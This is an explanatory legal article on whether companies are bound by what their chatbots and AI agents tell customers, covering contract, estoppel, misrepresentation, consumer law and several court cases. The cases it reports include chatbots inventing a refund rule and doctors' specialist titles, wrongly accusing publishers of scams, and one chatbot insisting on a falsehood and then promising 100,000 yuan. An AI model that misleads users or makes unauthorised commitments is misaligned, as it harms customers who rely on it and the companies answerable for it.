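# When is a company bound by what its AI agent promises? Apparent authority, disclaimers and the design of agents

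## What makes a company's statement legally binding?

Many companies now let software answer their customers. A chatbot talks with customers on a company's behalf. An AI agent can also take actions, such as issuing a refund or placing an order. The company that puts either in front of customers is the deployer, whether it built the system or bought it.

Sometimes a chatbot gives an answer that nobody at the company approved, such as a discount that does not exist or a refund rule more generous than the written one. Whether the company must honour the answer or compensate the customer depends mostly on law that judges and legislators developed for human staff and printed notices. A customer can sue in contract, in promissory estoppel or for negligent misrepresentation. A public authority can also enforce consumer law against the company.

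### Four kinds of statement

Whether a chatbot's statement binds the company depends largely on what sort of statement it is. "You can have this sofa for £600 if you order today" is an offer. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) quotes the standard American definition from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, under which a person makes an offer by expressing willingness to make a bargain in a way that justifies the other person in thinking that agreeing will conclude it. The Restatements are treatises in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practitioners, sets out general principles of American common law. Courts need not follow them but often do.

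"We will refund £400 of what you paid last week" is a promise about an existing contract. The customer has already bought, so the issue is whether the company has taken on a new obligation. "The frame is solid oak" is a statement of fact. It doesn't commit the company to any future action, but a customer who believes it can lose money if it is false.

Statements of policy are harder to classify, because the same wording can be a promise or a mere description. Two English cases went opposite ways. In one, members of the Association of British Travel Agents displayed its notice describing its scheme to protect customers if a tour operator failed. The Court of Appeal held by a majority in 1995 that an ordinary member of the public would take the notice as legally binding, according to The Independent's *Bowerman and another v Association of British Travel Agents Ltd*. In the other, a parent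 company wrote to a bank that its policy was to keep a subsidiary able to meet its debts. The subsidiary defaulted and the bank sued. The same court held that the letter stated a present fact and promised nothing about the future, as isurv's *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* recounts. A shopper reading a chatbot's account of a refund policy seems closer to the travel agent's customer than to the bank.

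One answer can also fall into several of these categories. "Customers get £400 back after purchase" describes a policy, but most shoppers would also take it as a promise. Lawyers do not have to choose one category in advance. A simple contract dispute might rest on five or six theories of recovery, according to Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, a set of American teaching materials.

### AI agents and legal agents

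A company can act only through people and the tools they use, so the law needs rules about whose words count as the company's. A legal agent is a person who has the power to change someone else's legal relations with outsiders. The person or company the agent acts for is the principal, and the outsider, here usually a customer, is the third party.

Actual authority is the power that the principal has given the agent. A shop assistant whose manager has told her she may approve refunds of up to £50 has no actual authority to approve larger ones.

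Apparent authority is the power that a third party reasonably believes the agent has, because of something the principal said or did. If the shop puts the same assistant behind a desk marked "Refunds", a customer who doesn't know about the £50 limit may be able to hold the shop to a larger refund. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) contrasts apparent authority with actual authority, which depends on the agent's own reasonable belief.

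An AI agent is not a legal agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, concludes that a computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as a go-between. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin likewise writes that a legal agent must be a legal person. American law treats a program as an instrumentality, a tool of whoever uses it, and Helms and colleagues argue that a tool can still commit its user to a contract. A court therefore has to treat the machine's output as the company's own statement, a step called attribution.

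### A worked example, and two ways to measure a loss

Suppose a retailer lists a sofa at £1,000. Its chatbot tells a shopper that anyone who buys the sofa will get £400 back, but the retailer has no such scheme. The shopper lets a rival's £900 offer for an equivalent sofa lapse and pays the £1,000. The retailer then refuses the refund.

In this example, the two sofas are equally good, and the shopper would have bought the rival's if the chatbot had not mentioned a refund. The shopper keeps the retailer's sofa and has no other losses. The shopper also honestly and reasonably believed the chatbot, no disclaimer applies, and a court attributes the chatbot's words to the retailer.

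Courts calculate damages in two main ways. The expectation measure puts the customer where they would be if the company had kept its promise, and the reliance measure puts them where they would be if the company had never made the statement.

| | Cost of a sofa to the shopper | Loss against the £1,000 paid |
|---|---|---|
| If the retailer had kept the promise (expectation) | £600 | £400 |
| If the chatbot had never made the statement (reliance) | £900 | £100 |

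The £100 is the value of the lost chance to buy elsewhere. The Restatement's commentary, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Remedies*, counts "foregoing opportunities to make other contracts" as a form of reliance. It adds that the reliance loss is ordinarily smaller than the expectation loss because it excludes the profit on the bargain. In one illustration, a builder agrees to put up a building for $100,000, and the work would cost the builder $90,000. If the owner pulls out before the builder has done anything, the builder's expectation loss is $10,000 and the reliance loss is zero.

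The reliance figure also depends much more on the facts. If there were no rival offer and the shopper would have paid £1,000 for this sofa anyway, the expectation loss would still be £400, but the reliance loss would be zero.

### Contract

A contract requires an offer, an acceptance, terms definite enough to enforce, and consideration, which is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. The parties must also intend to create legal relations, but courts judge that intention objectively. Lord Clarke said in the UK Supreme Court in 2010 that, under English law, whether the parties are bound depends on what they communicated by words or conduct, not on their "subjective state of mind" (quoted in the UKSC Blog's *Case comment RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Muller GmbH*).

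Under this objective test, the retailer can be bound by its chatbot's answer even if no manager meant to give £400 refunds, as long as a reasonable shopper would have read the answer as a commitment. The test doesn't cover offers that no reasonable person would take seriously. Helms and colleagues point to a 1999 case in which an American court rejected a man's claim that a soft-drink advertisement had offered him a Harrier jet. A £400 refund on a £1,000 sofa is generous, but it is easier to take seriously because shops do run sales at 40% off.

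Vagueness can also defeat a claim. Helms and colleagues imagine a share-trading app whose chatbot answers "Certainly!" when a customer asks whether the company will reverse a losing trade. The customer could argue that making a trade was consideration for a promise of protection. The company could reply that the exchange was too hypothetical and vague to be an agreement.

The sofa promise is clearer. The shopper gave consideration for it by paying £1,000 for the sofa and the promised refund together. The retailer has broken a term of the contract and owes £400 in damages on the expectation measure. The amount is the same however carefully the retailer tested the chatbot.

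Timing can change the result. If the chatbot first mentions the refund the day after the purchase, the shopper has given nothing new in return, and on the traditional rule there is no contract to pay it. (American sales law is looser here: under the Uniform Commercial Code, an agreed change to a contract for goods needs no fresh consideration.)

UK law makes it easier for consumers to hold traders to their statements when buying services. Under section 50 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, what a trader or someone acting on its behalf tells a consumer about the trader or the service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy or when making a later decision about the service. The section would cover a contract to clean a sofa, but not the sale of the sofa itself. According to the Act's official notes, one reason for the section is that a trader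 might otherwise argue that its own statements did not bind it.

### Promissory estoppel

People sometimes rely on promises they gave nothing in exchange for. In *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, a nineteenth-century Alabama case, a man wrote to his brother's widow that if she came to see him he would let her have a place to raise her family. She gave up her home and moved some sixty miles. Two years later he made her leave. A majority of the court held that his promise was a mere gratuity and that she could not sue on it.

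American courts later developed promissory estoppel to deal with such cases. Under section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a promise is binding if the person making it should reasonably expect it to lead someone to act or refrain from acting, it does so, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. Suppose the chatbot promises the £400 while the shopper can still return the sofa, and the shopper keeps it for that reason. Nobody asked the shopper to keep the sofa in exchange for the refund, so a contract claim may fail, but an estoppel claim might succeed.

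The amount a customer can recover under promissory estoppel is less predictable than in contract, because section 90 allows a court to limit the remedy "as justice requires". The drafters wanted that flexibility, according to *The Many Faces of Promissory Estoppel*, a study of more than three hundred American cases decided between 1981 and 2008. Under the commentary reprinted by Open Casebook, full enforcement is often appropriate, but a court may instead award only what the customer lost by relying on the promise. Damages should not normally leave the customer better off than if the company had kept its promise.

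Two of the illustrations suggest how much a company might owe for a chatbot's error. In one, a distributor mistakenly tells an applicant that a radio manufacturer has accepted him as a dealer, and the applicant spends $1,150 getting ready. The distributor owes him the $1,150 but not the profit he would have made on the radios. In the other, the distributor gives the false information deliberately, with the manufacturer's approval, and has the applicant buy a former dealer's assets to satisfy one of the manufacturer's obligations. The manufacturer then owes the lost profit as well. An unintended chatbot error is closer to the honest mistake, which suggests an award of £100 for the sofa. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the intermediary pays in the first illustration and a chatbot has no money of its own. It is safest to say only that estoppel gives the shopper some amount up to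 £400.

That is the American position. English courts have traditionally allowed promissory estoppel only as a defence, so an English shopper could not ordinarily use it to sue for the refund.

### Negligent misrepresentation

This claim belongs to tort, the law of civil wrongs, and does not require a promise. The customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. The Civil Resolution Tribunal listed these requirements in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian decision about an airline's chatbot.

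The shopper must find an assertion of fact in what the chatbot wrote, because a promise is not a false statement merely because the company later breaks it. The chatbot's statement that the retailer runs a £400 refund scheme is an assertion of fact.

It is less obvious who was careless, because a program cannot be negligent in the way an employee can. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed this point in July 2026. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports its view that a court should look for carelessness in the decisions that let the false output through, such as those about design, testing and deployment. The Taskforce also thought that a court would probably treat the words of a chatbot on a business's website as statements by or on behalf of the business. Whittaker,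 who belonged to the expert group behind the statement, adds in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs, because the system is not a legal person. The Taskforce's statement is not law, and Whittaker acknowledges that very few cases on AI liability have reached the courts.

In negligence, the shopper recovers the reliance measure, £100, if the retailer was careless, but nothing if the chatbot made an error despite the retailer's reasonable care. In English law, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 improves the shopper's odds somewhat. When a false statement leads someone into a contract with the company that made it, the company has to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement.

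### Public enforcement of consumer law

The three claims so far belong to the customer, but consumer-protection law also lets public authorities act against companies that mislead the public. In Britain the main authority is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). According to its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), businesses are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another firm supplied the system. In one of the guidance's examples, an AI agent handles refund requests. The CMA expects the business to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, and to correct errors quickly.

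A company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and will "possibly" have to compensate customers too. A fine goes to the state, and an order to fix the chatbot protects future shoppers. Unless the authority also secures compensation, the sofa buyer who paid £1,000 gets nothing. A single shopper cannot make the authority take up the case.

### Why the route matters

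A defence that defeats one claim may fail against another. Proof of careful testing can defeat a negligence claim but not a contract claim. A retailer can defeat claims in both estoppel and negligence by showing that the shopper would have bought the sofa anyway, but it would still owe £400 if the refund was a term of the sale. Lack of consideration defeats a contract claim but not an American estoppel claim.

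The differences grow with the number of customers, and a chatbot can repeat one mistake many times before anyone notices. If 10,000 shoppers bought sofas on the facts above, the retailer would owe them £4 million in contract. In negligence it would owe £1 million, and only if it had been careless.

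## What have courts decided about company chatbots?

Few courts have ruled on what a company's chatbot told someone, and most of those rulings come from low in the court system or are still open to appeal. Earlier cases dealt with automated transactions, such as trades between computer programs in Singapore's *Quoine v. B2C2* and an online flight booking in a 2012 German ruling. In the newer cases, a chatbot answered a person's question in ordinary language, and the answer was wrong. The best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the customer won in Canada in February 2024.

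### A refund rule that did not exist

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the site, where the stated rule was that customers could not claim the reduced fare after their trip.

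Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day and a return ticket five days later, both at full price. An Air Canada employee told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars), but there was no evidence that they discussed claiming the reduction afterwards. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem in order to update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay the refund.

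The dispute went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims quickly and informally. One tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided it on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Moffatt did not name a legal ground but said they had relied on the chatbot, which Rivers treated as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. He considered no other claim, so the decision does not hold that the chatbot made a contract for Air Canada or had apparent authority to change the refund rule.

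Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Accounts of the case, such as National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, report that the airline called the chatbot a separate entity, but that phrase is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument. He wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was simply part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for all the information on it, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

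The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Finally, Air Canada relied on its tariff, the document containing its contract terms with passengers. The airline described the relevant terms but did not supply them, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. The decision leaves open whether a well-drafted term would have protected the airline.

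Rivers found Air Canada careless on very little evidence. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system its chatbot was, and Rivers didn't say in the decision whether a language model composed the answer or an employee wrote it in advance. Rivers inferred a lack of reasonable care from the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page, and from the airline's failure to explain it. A company that gave the tribunal records of its testing and monitoring would have a better chance of defeating the same claim.

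### How much was Moffatt owed?

Rivers chose the reliance measure, which he said courts generally calculate as the price paid minus the market value at the time of sale. He put the market value of the bereavement fare at $380 each way, before taxes and charges, because Air Canada had offered no other figure.

| | Paid | At the bereavement fare |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto | $794.98 | $474.23 |
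| Toronto to Vancouver | $845.38 | $505.25 |
| Total, according to the tribunal | $1,630.36 | $979.48 |

Rivers awarded the difference, $650.88, in damages. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. Rivers refused to deduct a $200 coupon that the airline had offered as a goodwill gesture, because Moffatt said they had not accepted it.

The tribunal seems to have made two small arithmetic errors. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36. The reduced outbound fare, made up of $380, $62.12 in charges and $22.11 in tax, is $464.23, not $474.23. By the tribunal's method, Moffatt should have received $670.88, which is $20 more than the tribunal awarded.

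A more important problem is that $650.88 is also what Moffatt would have received if Air Canada had honoured the rule that the chatbot described. That is the expectation measure, which is used in contract. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full fare. On that finding, Moffatt would have stayed at home and kept the $1,630.36, but because they did fly, the value of the flights has to be deducted from that sum.

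If a last-minute seat was worth what the airline was charging for it, Moffatt lost nothing. The loss is harder to determine if it depends on what the flights were worth to Moffatt. Moffatt was presumably willing to pay $979.48 but not $1,630.36, so the flights were worth something between those amounts to them, and the loss was between zero and $650.88. Rivers awarded the full $650.88.

The figure can also be justified as reliance loss. Air Canada did offer a bereavement fare, and its complaint was that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure for getting it. Without the chatbot's answer, Moffatt might have read the linked page, applied before travelling and paid $979.48. In that case the reliance loss is exactly $650.88. Moffatt would be like the sofa buyer who gave up a rival's cheaper offer, except that here the cheaper offer came from the same company.

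This is probably the best defence of the award, but Rivers made no finding that Moffatt would have applied in advance or that the airline would have approved the fare in time. The defence also depends on the discount having existed. If a chatbot invents a discount that the company has never offered, *Moffatt* gives little support for awarding the discount's full value in a negligence claim.

The decision has been widely discussed, but it doesn't bind any court. National Magazine commented that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't be written in small claims court.

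### Is the company responsible for an answer nobody chose?

A much more senior court has since examined the argument that Air Canada barely developed. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in western Germany, ruled for the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW against Aesthetify GmbH, which offers minimally invasive cosmetic treatments (case 4 UKl 3/25). Its two managing directors work there as doctors, appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick" and, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), have their own reality show.

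On 3 April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website gave false answers to three questions:

- Are Rick and Nick specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery? The chatbot answered that they were.
- Which specialist title do they hold? It answered that both were specialists in aesthetic medicine.
- Are they specialists? It answered that they were specialists in aesthetic treatments.

After each answer, the chatbot offered to book an appointment. In Germany, a doctor becomes a specialist by completing recognised further training and passing an examination. Neither man had done so, and the titles in the second and third answers do not exist.

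The association sent Aesthetify a formal warning a week later. The company switched the chatbot off and then had it altered. A new instruction made it answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter removed the word from its answers. Aesthetify admitted that the earlier answers were wrong and called them a regrettable technical oversight. But it refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the chatbot gave such answers again, or to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning, so the association sued.

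The claim was based on the German Unfair Competition Act, which forbids misleading commercial practices likely to lead consumers to make decisions they would not otherwise make. A consumer association can ask for an injunction against such a practice without showing that the practice misled any particular customer. These cases start in the higher regional courts, so no lower court had heard this one.

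Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its own conduct. It said the chatbot worked autonomously, from statistical probabilities, with no human decision behind any single answer. It also said no one could establish whether the errors came from the wording of the questions, faulty training data, missing safeguards or a combination of these. This is often called the "black box" problem. It added that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's web pages and similar material, none of which called the directors specialists.

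The Hamm court held that a company's conduct includes what it does by technical means. It relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about a program that assembled contracts from users' answers. The Federal Court had treated the program's output as the conduct of the company behind it. The Hamm judges acknowledged that people had written that program's text blocks beforehand, which may not be true of a chatbot's answers. They did not think this difference mattered, because both programs handled each request without human involvement and people had decided to use both.

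The court held Aesthetify responsible for what its chatbot said because the company had enough control over it. Aesthetify was responsible for running the chatbot, could set the limits within which it answered, and had decisive influence over how it communicated with the public. As proof of this control, the court pointed out that the company had stopped the false answers without difficulty once it knew about them. The court therefore considered the chatbot only a technical means of communicating with potential patients.

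The repair is fairly weak evidence. Blocking one word shows that a company can stop a known error, but not that it could have prevented errors nobody had thought of. However, the court's test is about control of the system as a whole, which a company can have without being able to predict each answer.

Aesthetify also argued that it had no duty to guard against errors it could not foresee. The court replied that the case law behind this argument covers companies that give other people an opportunity to break the law, such as online marketplaces. A chatbot is not another person, so Aesthetify had broken the law itself. The court added that the argument would have failed anyway, because the error was foreseeable. People considering cosmetic treatment want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and Aesthetify advertised the titles of the doctors who had them. It should therefore have expected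 the question, realised that the chatbot might invent an answer, and fixed the problem before launch. Standards in health care are also especially strict.

DLA Piper suggests that *Moffatt* and the Hamm case may show courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots' statements. That is a fair description of the main reasoning in Hamm, which would apply no matter how carefully the company had tested its chatbot. It fits *Moffatt* less well, because Rivers had to find that Air Canada was careless, even if he needed little evidence for that.

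The two cases also led to very different remedies. The Hamm court prohibited Aesthetify from describing its directors by the three titles. Each further breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000 for the company or up to six months in custody for its directors. The company also had to pay the €260. The court granted the injunction even though the company had repaired the chatbot, because German courts presume that a company may repeat a breach and normally drop that presumption only if the company gives an undertaking backed by a penalty. No patient took part in the case or received any money, and the court did not need to consider whether a chatbot can bind a company to a contract.

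The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case depends on new legal questions about who is responsible for a chatbot's false information, as CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports. The judgment was not final in June 2026, and the Federal Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

A lower German court reached a similar conclusion about a search engine two weeks after the Hamm ruling. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled on the AI-written summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) identifies the search engine as Google. The claimants were two publishing companies that said the summaries had damaged their reputation, rather than customers complaining about a promise.

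Google's autocomplete suggested searching for one publisher's name together with the German word for a scam. For that search, Google's AI summary answered "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It had confused the publishers with other firms, a connection that none of the linked pages made. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, because they went beyond the linked pages and only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. It granted an interim injunction against most of the allegations.

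Google had developed its own AI, whereas Aesthetify had hired a contractor. This made no difference to the court in Hamm, because the Unfair Competition Act makes a business responsible for what others do on its behalf. In such cases, a company that buys a chatbot from a supplier is therefore no better off than one that builds its own.

### Should customers know better than to trust a chatbot?

All three companies argued that people could have checked the chatbot's answer. In a negligent misrepresentation claim, this argument bears on whether the customer's reliance was reasonable. Under German competition law, it bears on whether the false answer could affect anyone's decision, which it would not if nobody believed it.

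Rivers rejected the argument, finding that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Aesthetify had argued before the Hamm court that people know AI answers are prone to error and would look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. The court said that no general experience supports this. It found that a large share of consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers, because people generally see machines as less prone to error than humans. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot for customers if they distrusted its answers.

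The court cited no survey for its finding about trust in machines, and that finding may become less accurate as more people come across invented answers from chatbots. The point about why the company installed the chatbot seems likely to last longer, because a company that invites customers to ask a chatbot questions can't easily argue that they should have ignored the answers.

Google made a subtler version of the argument in Munich, saying that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. Even assuming this was true, the court held that a speaker generally remains liable for a false statement that further research would disprove. It compared the summaries to newspaper front pages. Publishers are liable for a misleading front page that is understandable on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The court also noted that the summary contained no hint that it might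 be unreliable, and that it would be much less useful if users had to check every link. A company that put a clear warning beside each answer could therefore try to distinguish its case from Google's.

The Hamm court left open whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a slanted question, because it found that the three questions were neither slanted nor suggestive. One of them was "Are Rick and Nick specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery?" So a customer can apparently ask whether something is true without losing protection, even if the question contains the false statement that the chatbot repeats. The court gave no guidance on users who argue with a chatbot, flatter it or instruct it to agree.

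### Rulings on a chatbot's promise

*Moffatt* and the two German cases were about false statements of fact. In two other cases, the claimant argued that a chatbot had made a promise, and the company won both.

The larger promise came from a Chinese app. On 29 June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. It gave him inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses, and when he objected it insisted that the campus existed. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*, the chatbot then wrote "I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" if the information was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's official admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and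 ran the app.

The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. The Zhejiang newspaper 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) reports four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

1. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.
2. The company had not used the model as a tool to set out or communicate its own intentions.
3. General social attitudes and business practice did not yet give Liang grounds for reasonable reliance on a randomly generated promise.
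4. There was no evidence that the company had ever indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

Liang also lost his claim that the false information had wronged him. The court held that a provider of generative AI is liable only if it was at fault. The provider did not have to guarantee accurate answers, but it had to warn users clearly that answers might be wrong and use industry-standard technical measures. The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents before answering. Liang said he had missed the chance to apply to the university, but he gave no evidence of any loss, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected his decisions about applying.

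Neither side appealed, so the decision is final. The judgment had not been published by February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). That commentary, by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, relies on the court's announcement.

The facts in the Hangzhou case were very different from those in the German and Canadian cases, so the rulings don't necessarily conflict. The app answered questions about any subject, and Liang was asking about a university that had nothing to do with the company. A retailer that installs a chatbot to explain its own refund policy is using it to communicate its terms, so the second reason would be hard to apply. The fourth could also be disputed, since the retailer has told customers to ask the chatbot.

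Liang's reliance was also unusually weak, because he had already told the chatbot it was wrong before it promised him money. A shopper who asks about a refund and gets a plausible answer has no such warning. The court's third reason depends on social attitudes and business practice, which can change. If companies routinely let AI agents grant refunds, it will become more reasonable for customers to believe a chatbot that offers one.

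The other case, *Smith v. Substack*, is American. Smith objected to unflattering posts about him on a blog hosted by Substack, a publishing platform. He emailed the company twenty to thirty complaints and queries between July and September 2023 and received no reply. In early 2024 he asked the chatbot in Substack's support section whether the company responded to complaints. It answered, "Yes, we respond to all complaints", and gave similar assurances about emails. Substack still did not reply, and Smith sued for promissory estoppel.

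Alex Tse, a magistrate judge in a federal trial court in California, dismissed the claim on 11 December 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) sets out the ruling at length. Tse held that the promise was too vague to enforce because the chatbot had not told Smith how or when Substack would respond. In theory, Substack was not yet in breach, since no deadline had passed.

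Smith had also failed to show that he had relied on the assurances to his detriment. He later said that they had led him to file a new criminal complaint, which he then withdrew, and that he had wasted time and the cost of a phone call to the police. Tse thought this was not substantial enough. The dates also didn't fit, because Smith filed the complaint in April 2024 and some of the assurances came in May. Smith had already had three opportunities to state his claim properly, so Tse did not give him another.

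Tse's reasons would apply equally if an employee had written "we respond to all complaints". The promise would have been just as vague, and Smith would have lost just as little by believing it. The sofa buyer from the earlier example would have a much stronger case on both points, because £400 is a definite sum and the buyer gave up a rival's offer to get it.

### The position in the United States

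No American court appears to have held a company to a promise that its chatbot made. DLA Piper wrote in June 2026 that American courts did not seem to have decided a case similar to *Moffatt* or the Hamm case. *Smith v. Substack* is the nearest ruling, and it leaves open how a court would treat a customer who received a clear promise and suffered a real loss.

The small sums involved may be one reason for the lack of cases. Moffatt's claim was for $880, and a company that receives a complaint like that will often find it cheaper to settle than to argue. A settlement leaves no ruling for other courts to follow. National Magazine quotes the lawyer Barry Sookman asking whether Air Canada would have been better off settling, though he added that it may have tried.

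Americans have also sued over chatbots' output on grounds that don't depend on whether a company must keep a promise. DLA Piper mentions claims for defamation, harm to users' mental health, and practising medicine or law without a licence. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge issued an early ruling in a suit by a man named Starbuck against Google over its AI, but put off deciding the novel questions in the case. These cases will probably influence how courts think about responsibility for AI systems, and California has already passed a law, AB 316, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

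In one American lawsuit, a business owner argues that OpenAI should be bound by a contract that its chatbot, ChatGPT, tried to sign. She is suing over confidentiality agreements that she says ChatGPT drafted badly, and her complaint includes a claim for breach of contract, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*.

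## Can software make a contract for the company that runs it?

On the usual view, a contract needs two parties who each intend to be bound. When a chatbot offers a shopper £400 back on a £1,000 sofa, only the shopper intends to make a bargain. Nobody at the retailer wrote, approved or knew about the offer, and the program can't make a promise on its own behalf. The retailer could argue that it never made an offer and that the shopper merely read text on a screen.

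There are two main answers to this argument. Many countries have statutes under which a contract can be formed without human review. Courts have reached similar results without a statute by asking what the company's conduct communicated to the customer. Much of this law dates from when people decided in advance everything a machine could offer, so it is less clear how well these rules fit a chatbot that composes its own sentences.

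### The American statutes

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated tool that can take a step by itself, or reply to an electronic record, "without review or action by an individual". A customer-service chatbot fits this definition even if it only answers questions, because a shopper's typed question is an electronic record and the chatbot responds without an employee checking the answer.

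Section 14 of the Act contains three rules:

- The electronic agents of two parties can form a contract with each other, even if no individual "was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached.
- An electronic agent and an individual can form a contract. One way is for the individual to do something they are free to refuse, knowing or having reason to know that it will cause the program to complete the deal.
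- The ordinary law of contract determines the terms.

The drafters explain in their official comment that section 14 "negates any claim that lack of human intent" at the time of contracting prevents a contract. The necessary intention, they write, "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act, and in their comment the drafters count what an electronic agent does as an act of the person using it.

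The retailer therefore can't escape the £400 refund just by showing that no employee saw the offer. The shopper could still lose, though, because the two sides agree that the retailer sold a sofa but disagree about whether the refund was one of the terms. Section 14 leaves that question to ordinary contract law, just as the Act leaves most errors made by the machine itself to the general law of mistake.

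The federal E-SIGN Act, passed in 2000, covers interstate and foreign commerce, but a state can largely replace its main rules by adopting the uniform Act. The two Acts define an electronic agent in almost the same way. E-SIGN's definition refers to the absence of human review "at the time of the action or response", so a retailer that reads its chat logs once a week is still using an electronic agent.

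Under the E-SIGN rule, in the U.S. Code's chapter on *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define when an action is attributable. A retailer could therefore accept the rule and still argue that a refund its AI agent invented was not attributable to it, and the shopper would need some other law to show that it was.

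### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. This one covers any computer system that can act without a person necessarily reviewing or intervening. It expressly includes "non-deterministic" systems, which can give different outputs for the same input, as most chatbots built on language models do.

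Article 5 resembles the American rules in that a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed the steps a machine took to form it. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A company cannot avoid attribution solely by showing that the outcome was unexpected.

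UNCITRAL's official guide to the Model Law (2025) lists factors that help identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits, and who benefited from the action. For a retailer's sofa chatbot, these factors all point to the retailer, even if another firm built the software and runs it. The retailer does not need to have known about the particular answer. However, attribution under article 7 establishes only whose action it was, and other law determines the action's legal consequences.

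Article 8 then gives the company a possible way out. The customer may not rely on the system's action if two conditions are both met:

1. The company could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The customer knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company did not expect it.

The first condition is hard to apply to language models. The retailer could not have predicted that its chatbot would invent a £400 refund, but it should know that chatbots sometimes invent things. Gilbert + Tobin make a similar point about the test, writing that "the unexpected is to be expected of AI". Almost every invented promise meets the condition if article 8 refers to the exact answer, but few do if it refers to the kind of answer.

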